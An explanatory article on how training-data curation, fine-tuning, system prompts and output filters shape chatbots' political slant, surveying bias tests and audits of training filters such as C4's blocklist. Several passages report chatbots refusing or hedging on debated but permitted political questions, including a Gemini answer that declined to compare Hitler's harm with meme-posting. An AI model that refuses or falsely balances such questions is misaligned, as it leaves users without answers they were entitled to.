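# How training-data curation and output filtering affect the political slant of chatbots

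## Where a chatbot's answers come from, and what "biased" can mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical system that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Many people now ask chatbots political questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which conversations with a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any attempt to persuade them.

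A chatbot has a political slant if its answers consistently lean towards one political side's positions, whether or not the lean is justified. A slant can arise unintentionally because the text a model learns from was already slanted. It can also come from curation (choosing, removing, reweighting or rewriting that text) or from decisions developers make after the model has learned from it.

### From web page to answer

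A developer starts building a model by gathering a very large collection of text, most of it from the public web. The developer decides which sites to copy and which archives to license, though site owners can block the copying or charge for it. Outsiders can examine the collection only if the developer publishes it, which few large companies do.

Raw web text contains a lot of spam and duplication, so developers run it through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which pages are good enough to train on. Developers then choose how heavily to use each source, for example by repeating encyclopedia articles several times and using forum posts once. Their reasons are usually not political, but these choices determine whose writing the model is trained on most. Outsiders can check the choices only where the developer releases the filter or the filtered text.

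AI companies generally disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers led from Stanford University, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. IBM scored 95, and xAI, the developer of Grok, scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added to the index that year. Still, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training data and notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

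Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus. A computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. What the model picks up about immigration or the climate depends on what the filtered text contains and in what proportions, since nobody writes opinions into the model at this stage. The developer decides how large the model is and how long the training lasts. Some developers release the weights so that anyone can run the model and question it, but the weights do not show which documents lie behind a given answer.

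A newly pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, to change how it answers. Staff, contractors or other models produce these examples under the developer's guidelines. Developers keep most of the examples private but sometimes publish the guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one published set, the Model Spec, which is the company's formal framework for how its models should behave.

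Developers also use a reward model, which scores answers, and train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Whoever supplies the preferences behind the scores, whether paid raters or people who write a list of principles, influences the chatbot's politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives an unusually direct view of such principles. The company rewarded its model Claude for answers that came closer to a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Outsiders cannot see how heavily each trait counted.

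The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. It is the easiest of these controls to change because it requires no new training. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its own chat service and reports that it can make "a substantial difference" to Claude's answers but is not foolproof. Other businesses that build products on Claude can write their own instructions and are not required to follow Anthropic's even-handedness standards, so the same model may lean differently in two products.

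Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer. The company that runs the search decides how to rank pages, and users can often see which pages the chatbot cited but not why those pages ranked above others. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test of political bias, which excludes web search because separate systems retrieve and select sources. A good result on that test therefore covers only part of what a ChatGPT user may see.

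The last stage is the output filter, a check separate from the model that blocks or replaces an answer before or after the user sees it. The developer sets it up, sometimes to satisfy a government. To the user, a filtered answer can look the same as a refusal, in which the model itself declines the request. Companies seldom publish their filter rules, so outsiders mostly rely on signs such as an answer that appears and then vanishes.

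Readers cannot tell from a lopsided answer which of these stages produced it, yet the remedy depends on the stage. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but may have to train the model again to undo a choice about pretraining text.

### Three standards of bias

A chatbot's slant is the political direction in which its answers lean. Calling the chatbot biased adds the claim that this slant is wrong by some standard, which people often don't specify. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Most disputes involve one of three standards.

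In one sense, an answer is biased if it strays in a consistent direction from the best measurements and research available. Omissions count too, since, as OpenAI observes, an answer can be slanted through framing and selective evidence even when each fact in it is correct. Giving two claims equal weight when the evidence for them is very unequal is false balance, which recent grading schemes count as a fault. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which drew its editorial rules from interviews with senior experts, includes false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims among the failures it looks for. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of xAI's encyclopedia and its volunteer-written rival, used a definition of neutrality under which an article should present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones.

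Another standard defines bias as departure from the spread of public opinion. Researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of a population. If the model's answers match those of one party's voters far more often than the public's do, they may call it biased. The method is easy to apply, but its premise is weak. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that the distribution of human opinion is neutral, or that the zero point of a political quiz is. Majorities can be mistaken about facts. Opinion also varies between countries, so the same answer could count as biased in one country but not in another.

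Stray and colleagues propose measuring people's approval of the answer instead. Two groups that disagree about an issue each give every possible answer an approval score between 0 and 1. The method discards any answer if another would raise one group's score without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap between the two scores. For example, three answers might score 0.80 and 0.40, 0.65 and 0.63, and 0.50 and 0.50. The third has no gap, but the method discards it because both groups prefer the second. The second is the neutral answer because its gap is smaller than the first's. A bland refusal could easily be like the third answer, favouring neither group but not serving either well.

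The third standard is unequal treatment of matched requests. Anthropic's version, the Paired Prompts method, sends a model two requests on the same contested topic from opposing political perspectives. The test uses 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics, and a second model grades the answers. It checks whether both requests received help of similar depth and quality, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. *Clash of Languages* (2026) follows the same rubric and subtracts the refusal or hedging score for the "pro" request from the corresponding score for the "con" request. A positive result means that the con side met more refusal or hedging.

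The subtraction has an obvious gap, because it gives zero both for a model that refuses to argue either side and for one that argues a true claim and a false claim equally forcefully.

The standards can conflict. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay arguing that human activity caused recent global warming, and another asks for one arguing that the sun did. The chatbot writes both, but adds a paragraph to the second saying that research has found the sun's contribution to be negligible. That paragraph is correct, so the chatbot does well when judged by the evidence, but it fails when judged by matched requests because only one essay has a caveat. If the developer removes the caveat, the responses match, but the second user gets a false claim with no correction. Judged by public opinion, a chatbot that named human activity every time someone asked would be slanted in a country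 where a third of people blamed natural causes, even though its answer would be correct.

OpenAI's definition has the same difficulty. It counts five behaviors as bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and declining political questions without good reason. But uneven coverage counts only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone must decide whether they exist for a given question before grading starts.

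### Four kinds of climate question

Climate change is a useful case for making that decision because political argument about it mixes quite different kinds of questions, such as how much the Earth has warmed, what caused the warming, how serious it is and what governments should do.

Measurements settle how much the Earth has warmed once someone has chosen a baseline to compare against and a period to average over. The usual baseline is the average for 1850–1900. According to *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, January to September 2026 was about 1.47 °C warmer than that. The twelve years from 2015 to 2026 are set to be the warmest on record. WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.43 °C above the baseline, give or take 0.13 °C, and 2024, the warmest full year so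 far, at 1.55 °C.

Single months can run well above the trend. November 2026 reached 2.05 °C, the first month on record above 2 °C, according to preliminary data from the EU's Copernicus programme reported in The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). A strong El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific, raised the figure. One such month does not breach the goals of the Paris climate agreement, which include holding warming below 2 °C, because they refer to averages over decades.

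*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts observed warming at 1.26 °C for the decade 2016–2025 and 1.39 °C for 2025 alone. The 2025 figure is slightly below WMO's, but the difference is well within the margin of error. An answer of "about 1.4 °C" for 2025 is therefore acceptable. A chatbot that gives "about 1.1 °C" as today's warming is probably repeating an older official figure, 1.09 °C for 2011–2020, from text written some years ago. This mistake is evidence of slant only if the chatbot's mistakes keep falling on the same side.

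Researchers can also check what caused the warming against measurements, though less directly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, in the *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* from its 2021 report. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, the previous report had found it "extremely likely", meaning 95 to 100% certain, that humans were the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. The newer statement is more certain, but it makes a slightly different claim because it does not say how much of the warming humans caused.

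Other studies estimate how much of the warming humans caused. Researchers can't rerun the past century without human influence, so they estimate the temperature response to each influence, such as greenhouse gases, airborne particles, the sun and volcanoes, and work out which contributions best account for the observed record. Forster and colleagues used three such methods and averaged their central estimates. One method combines observed warming with estimates of each influence's heating or cooling effect, and the other two combine observed warming with climate-model simulations. Of the 1.26 °C of warming in 2016–2025, they attribute 1.24 °C to humans, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The top of the range exceeds the observed total because natural influences may have cooled the planet slightly. Human-induced warming is rising by about 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C.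 A chatbot that attributes essentially all of the warming to humans is therefore giving the best estimate, and one that calls the human role an open question is wrong by the standard of evidence.

The seriousness of the warming can be checked only in part. WMO's figure for sea level in 2025, about 11 cm above the 1993 level, is a measurement. The warning by UN climate experts that sustained warming of 2 °C would destroy virtually all warm-water coral reefs is a projection, which later observations could confirm or refute. Whether such losses amount to an emergency depends on how much a person cares about reefs, poorer countries or people not yet born. WMO's March announcement includes both its temperature figures and a declaration by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that the global climate is in "a state of emergency". A chatbot that passes on both as scientific findings presents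 a judgement as if it were a measurement, even if most readers would share the judgement.

Measurements alone can't settle what to do about climate change. Economists can estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and whom it would cost most, and a chatbot can get those estimates right or wrong, but whether the tax is worth having depends on values. Stray and colleagues made the same distinction when choosing issues for their study. They wanted questions like whether people favour carbon taxes, and excluded questions like whether climate change is occurring. Equal treatment of matched requests and approval from both sides are sensible tests for answers to the policy question, but either test could reward false balance if applied to answers about the temperature record.

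Users rarely separate questions about trend, cause, seriousness and policy. Someone who asks whether the climate crisis justifies a ban on petrol cars is asking about policy while assuming that climate change is a crisis, and the reply will probably also rely on claims about trend and cause. Anyone grading that reply for bias has to separate these claims first and judge each by a standard that fits it.

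## What tests and users say about the slant of current chatbots

Most published tests find that chatbots lean left on American political questions, but the results differ on how far they lean and which lean most. Google's Gemini models were the most slanted in a January 2025 study, but Google's models were the least slanted in another study that May. Some of the differences arise because companies replace their models every few months. The rest come from how testers word the questions, limit the answers and score them.

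### The Washington Post test

On June 24, 2026, the Washington Post published a test of six models. The newspaper asked each model 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The topics included the death penalty, trans rights and whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The left-only share was 70% for V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3. The share was 50% for Arya, which the social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only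 left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave only the left-leaning position more often than only the right-leaning one. On trans rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which is also the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder suspects that someone adjusted the model on that topic, though a single answer is weak evidence.

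The score depends on whether an answer presents both sides, which is reasonable for the death penalty but works less well for the question about conquest. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, that new territory could strengthen the US economy, and the scoring counts this as balance.

The Post also told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication in which the author removed these conditions in steps.

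| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Word limit removed | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| All instructions removed | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| All instructions and fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the instructions cut GPT-5.5's left-only share by more than half, even though none of them mentioned politics. A model limited to 30 words has little room to present a second side. The author also suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue a case, but the differences in that part of the experiment were within the margin of error. People sometimes ask chatbots for very short answers, so the Post's figure describes a real but unusual situation.

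The last step in the table is more debatable. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as the one on conquest, where few Republicans hold the position the Post counted as right-leaning. But the cut-off is the author's own choice, and users also ask chatbots about unpopular positions.

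An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, so the author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, grade the answers again for preference. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 29.5% and zero. When graded for overall leaning, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of center, but only 10.5% were solidly on the left. GPT-5.5 therefore leans left under ordinary conditions, usually moderately.

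The graders come from the same companies as the models they graded. On the simple labels, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's judgment in 178 of 180 cases. For the finer grades, the author had the two models check each other and reviewed a random subset by hand.

### What users see in the answers

In the Post's test, the testers decided what counted as left or right. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans decide instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models, showed people pairs of answers and collected 180,126 assessments. The answers were anonymous, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so people could not mark down an answer because they disliked the company behind it.

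*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. Both parties rated xAI's models as having the second-highest left slant. OpenAI's models were rated highest, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. On average, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

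The most persuasive part of the study is that people in both parties saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, the ratings might have reflected their own views more than the chatbots' answers. It is also easy to see what people were reacting to. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

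The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that people rated Grok the most left-leaning and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted, rather than to answers that leaned their own way.

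Westwood and colleagues also tested a remedy by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, with words such as "complex" and "balance", and people saw less slant in them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. A developer could make this correction by adding one line to the system prompt.

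Applying the same instruction to every question would be risky, because an instruction that improves an answer about the death penalty could worsen one about the temperature record. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and got the answer that each person must decide. Hall also told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

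Westwood and colleagues doubt that people in their study were mistaking facts for politics, because the topics mostly concerned values and people of both parties saw slant. That mistake is more of a concern with climate science. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, published in PLOS Climate, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims and then report how credible they found both the claims and ChatGPT's responses. Wang also used software to analyze the conversations for features such as tone, formality, bias and appeals to authority.

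How credible people found the responses depended mainly on the reader. People who accepted the scientific consensus found them more credible, as did those who paid more attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. People also gave higher ratings to responses with a more positive tone or richer content. These correlations do not show that accepting the consensus makes someone trust ChatGPT. However, they point to a problem with using readers' reactions as the target for climate answers, because a developer who adjusted the answers until doubters and accepters found them equally credible might have to make them less accurate.

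### The critics' measurements

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, presents the critics' case most fully. Rozado objects to relying on political quizzes because they force a model to pick from fixed options, which users seldom do. He used four methods on 20 conversational models and combined the results. He also tested six base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and two models deliberately fine-tuned to lean left or right.

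One method compares a model's vocabulary with that of Congress. From congressional remarks made between 2010 and 2022, Rozado picked 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "illegal immigrants". He then had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and counted the phrases. To compare the counts he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two frequency distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. A model's score is:

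JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

Every conversational model had a negative score, meaning that its phrasing was closer to the Democrats'. As a check, Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with the outlets' published bias ratings. He concedes that Democrats' favorite phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make any ordinary writer's score more negative.

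For the next two methods, Rozado used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label the models' policy recommendations as left, center or right, and to label the tone of their comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. The conversational models' recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and their comments were warmer about figures on the left. Whether that gap is a bias depends on how warmly each person deserves to be described. Last, Rozado gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each. On average, the conversational models scored left of center on both economic and social questions.

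In the combined ranking, Gemma, a small Google model, was the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the most biased. Rozado warns that a different mix of methods might have changed the order.

The base models also leaned left, but only mildly, and they scored near the center on the quizzes. Rozado suggests that fine-tuning may add to a slant already present after pretraining, or that base models may have a slant hidden by noise, because they often write incoherently. Rozado does not claim that developers deliberately introduced the slant.

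Other critics test chatbots for false statements instead of one-sidedness. In August 2026 the conservative site HotAir publicized one such test, by the group Just Facts. *Artificial Ignorance* (Welborn, 2026), the HotAir item, accused leading chatbots of spreading political falsehoods. Welborn tagged it with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and child hunger statistics.

A test like this judges answers by the evidence, so it is only as reliable as its answer key. For example, far more children live in households that struggle to afford food than go without meals. If a question about child hunger doesn't specify which group to count, the test can mark a correct answer as false. A question about warming that doesn't specify a baseline has the same problem.

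Scores that combine accuracy and bias are also hard to interpret. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to the same four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the company's finding that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. Readers cannot tell from the 90% figure how many answers were biased, because an answer with a poor source and no political lean would also fail.

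### The developers' own figures

In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of its Llama 4 models, Meta conceded the critics' main point that all leading models have historically leaned left on debated topics. Meta blamed the kinds of text available on the internet but offered no evidence for that cause. Rozado's mild results for base models suggest that it may be only part of the explanation.

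Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. Meta did not publish the questions or the rate of strongly leaning answers, so readers cannot tell how high that rate was before it halved.

OpenAI's October 2025 test is better documented. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to equally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five kinds of bias that OpenAI defined, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote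 to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. This estimate covers every response, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, up to a tenth of those could be biased without the total exceeding 0.01%. The company acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely users ask slanted political questions.

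In Anthropic's November 2025 results from its Paired Prompts test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as roughly equal. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, well above the rate Meta had reported from its own questions.

Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have affected the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample, its even-handedness grades matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

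The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a pair with one non-answer counts as equal treatment.

### Why the methods disagree

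The results for three companies show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado: rank among 20 models (1 = least biased) | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 19 | GPT-4o: 17 | Grok Beta: 2 |
| Westwood and colleagues: left slant that users perceived, among 8 companies | lowest | highest | second highest |
| Anthropic: even-handedness on matched requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | GPT-5: 89% | Grok 4: 96% |
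| Washington Post, as reported by The Decoder: left-only answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% | GPT-5.5: 80% | Grok 4.3: 40% |

OpenAI's models do comparatively badly in every row, so that result is unlikely to come from any one test's method. Google's position changes the most. Google may have reduced the slant, since Gemini went through several versions between the first row and the last, but none of these tests compared the old and new versions directly.

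Grok's results need a different explanation. Grok 4 was almost perfectly even-handed in Anthropic's test, yet in the same year Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right. Anthropic asked for help with a position the user had already chosen, and a model can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax. The survey used open questions, which leave the position up to the model, and the same model may favor the tax every time. People who mostly want help arguing a case would notice much less slant in such a model than people who ask it what to think.

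The choice of grader matters too. Hall reports that when language models grade other models' answers for bias, their grades frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans, and objects to companies using their own models as graders. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognized far-left articles 19.2% of the time and far-right ones 2.0% of the time. A grader with the same tendency would overstate how far left answers leaned. This may be a weakness in Rozado's second method, although labeling news articles differs from labeling policy recommendations.

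Human graders avoid this problem, but what they measure depends on their instructions. *Clash of Languages* used a statistical measure to place each passage between a model's own "pro" and "con" texts, then checked the measure's neutral point against human readers' judgments of 98 passages from 11 models. The readers were told to judge which way a passage leaned and to disregard whether it was factually correct. Those instructions are right for measuring slant, but a passage at the neutral point could still be factually wrong.

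Nearly all these tests also place the political center where Americans would. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 supported single-payer health care, a left-leaning position in the United States, but conservatives in many other countries also support public health systems. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used a questionnaire for candidates in Denmark's 2022 general election. The chatbots scored in the center or left of it, and all the most popular ones tended to favor particular parties. *Clash of Languages* found that a model's neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt. ChatGPT's score on an American test may therefore be a poor guide to the answers a user in Copenhagen gets in Danish.

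## The politics of open training sets and of the filters that produce them

Meta blames the left lean of chatbots on the text on the internet. Outsiders cannot check this for Meta's own models because Meta does not publish its training text, but a few developers of open models do. Researchers who examined these open training sets found more left-leaning than right-leaning political text in them, and found that models tend to take the positions most common in the text. It is harder to show that the text caused the positions, or that filters caused the imbalance.

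### The word blocklist in C4

Most open training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of the archive's April 2019 snapshot. Google trained models such as T5 and LaMDA on C4. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated the corpus and examined what the filters had removed.

Most of the filters check a page's form. They drop lines that have fewer than three words or lack a final punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages to which a language detector assigns less than a 99% probability of being in English. Another filter drops any page containing even one word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes slurs but also the word "sex". The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's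 autocomplete suggestions.

The other filters cut the English part of the snapshot from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million, and the blocklist cut it further to 365 million. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters, but 21% of their text. The removed pages were much longer than average, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

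Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Groups of mostly sexual material accounted for 31% of the pages, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive, and several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers identified these dialects with a model that others had built from 60 million tweets.

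These results show that a crude rule with no political purpose can reduce the amount of text on a politically contested subject. They leave open whether the blocklist gave C4 a political slant, because a page about same-sex marriage can argue for or against it, and the study did not count how many of the removed pages leaned left or right.

In an early study, Dodge and colleagues also compared training text with a model's answers. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for favorable descriptions and "Arab" for unfavorable ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% of those near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles, at 4.5 percentage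 points, and absent from its Al Jazeera articles. A developer's choice of news sites may therefore affect what a model associates with a group of people, although the researchers did not test this by training a new model on different sites.

### The quality filter behind GPT-3

OpenAI used a trained classifier to pick out good pages for GPT-3, released in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish random text from Common Crawl from an equal amount of writing that developers commonly assume to be good. That writing came from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

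The classifier gives each word and word pair a weight, adds up the weights for a page and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. The rebuilt version was right 91.7% of the time on text it was not trained on. A page's score depends only on how closely it resembles an encyclopedia, a book or something popular on Reddit.

Politics could enter such a filter through Reddit's users and the sites they link to. In 2016, 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, and the most common sites in OpenWebText include the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. To see whose writing the filter scores highest, Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to census data about its neighborhood.

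Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. For example, the average score rose by one percentage point for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree. Together, these factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

The filter also gave lower scores to newspapers in Republican areas. After adjusting for education, home values and other factors, Gururangan and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in a county's 2016 Republican vote share was associated with a drop of about 1.1 points in the average score. But when they added vote share to the analysis, the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant. Republican counties are often rural, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effect of politics from the effect of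 rural location. The researchers think wealth and geography explain differences in student writing better than parents' politics do, and they left vote share out of their main analysis.

An article's subject affected its score far more than its county did. Opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter therefore favors political writing over many other kinds, and this may affect a model's politics more than the small penalty on rural schools does.

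The filter did not favor accurate writing. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from outlets they consider unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. The filter gave a 93% chance of being high quality to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer correctly about vaccines or the climate can't rely on this kind of filter to keep false claims out of the training data.

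### What newer audits add

Both of these filters are several years old, and the developers of current chatbots reveal less about theirs. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports to see how developers remove harmful text before pretraining. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned no method. Google's report on Gemini said only that the company filters according to its own policies.

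Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven published filters on web pages from August 2024. They identified the people named on each page and measured how much of the text about each group every filter removed. C4's blocklist removed 2.3% of the sentences about Western men and 4.2% of those about Western women. A quality filter modeled on pages popular with Reddit users removed far more, and it removed more about Western men (44.6%) than about Western women (33.1%). The study measured gender and origin, so its results don't show which party each filter would favor. But since two common filters can have opposite effects on the same group, a developer who combines several can't easily predict the overall effect.

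Researchers have also started to count political text directly. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by Jaebeom You and colleagues, examines text on 15 contested topics in C4. The researchers had a language model label the text while playing several personas, so the result would not depend on one point of view. They found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics.

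C4 therefore leans left on LGBTQ rights even though its blocklist removed a disproportionate share of pages about gay people. The blocklist may still have strengthened or weakened that lean. Running the same count on the version of C4 without the blocklist, which Dodge and colleagues published, would show whether it did.

### Counting left and right in the data of three open models

The most detailed count comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they revised in 2026 to cover newer models. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training sets overlap as little as possible. For OLMo 3 they also had the fine-tuning data. During fine-tuning, the model learns first from example answers and then from pairs of answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred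 answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The pretraining sets are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues sampled documents uniformly at random. They aimed for 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining set and 200,000 from most of the others, and used the whole DPO set. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as non-English documents.

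Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a document took and what it omitted. If only one model labeled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labeled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used.

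| Training set | Purpose | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
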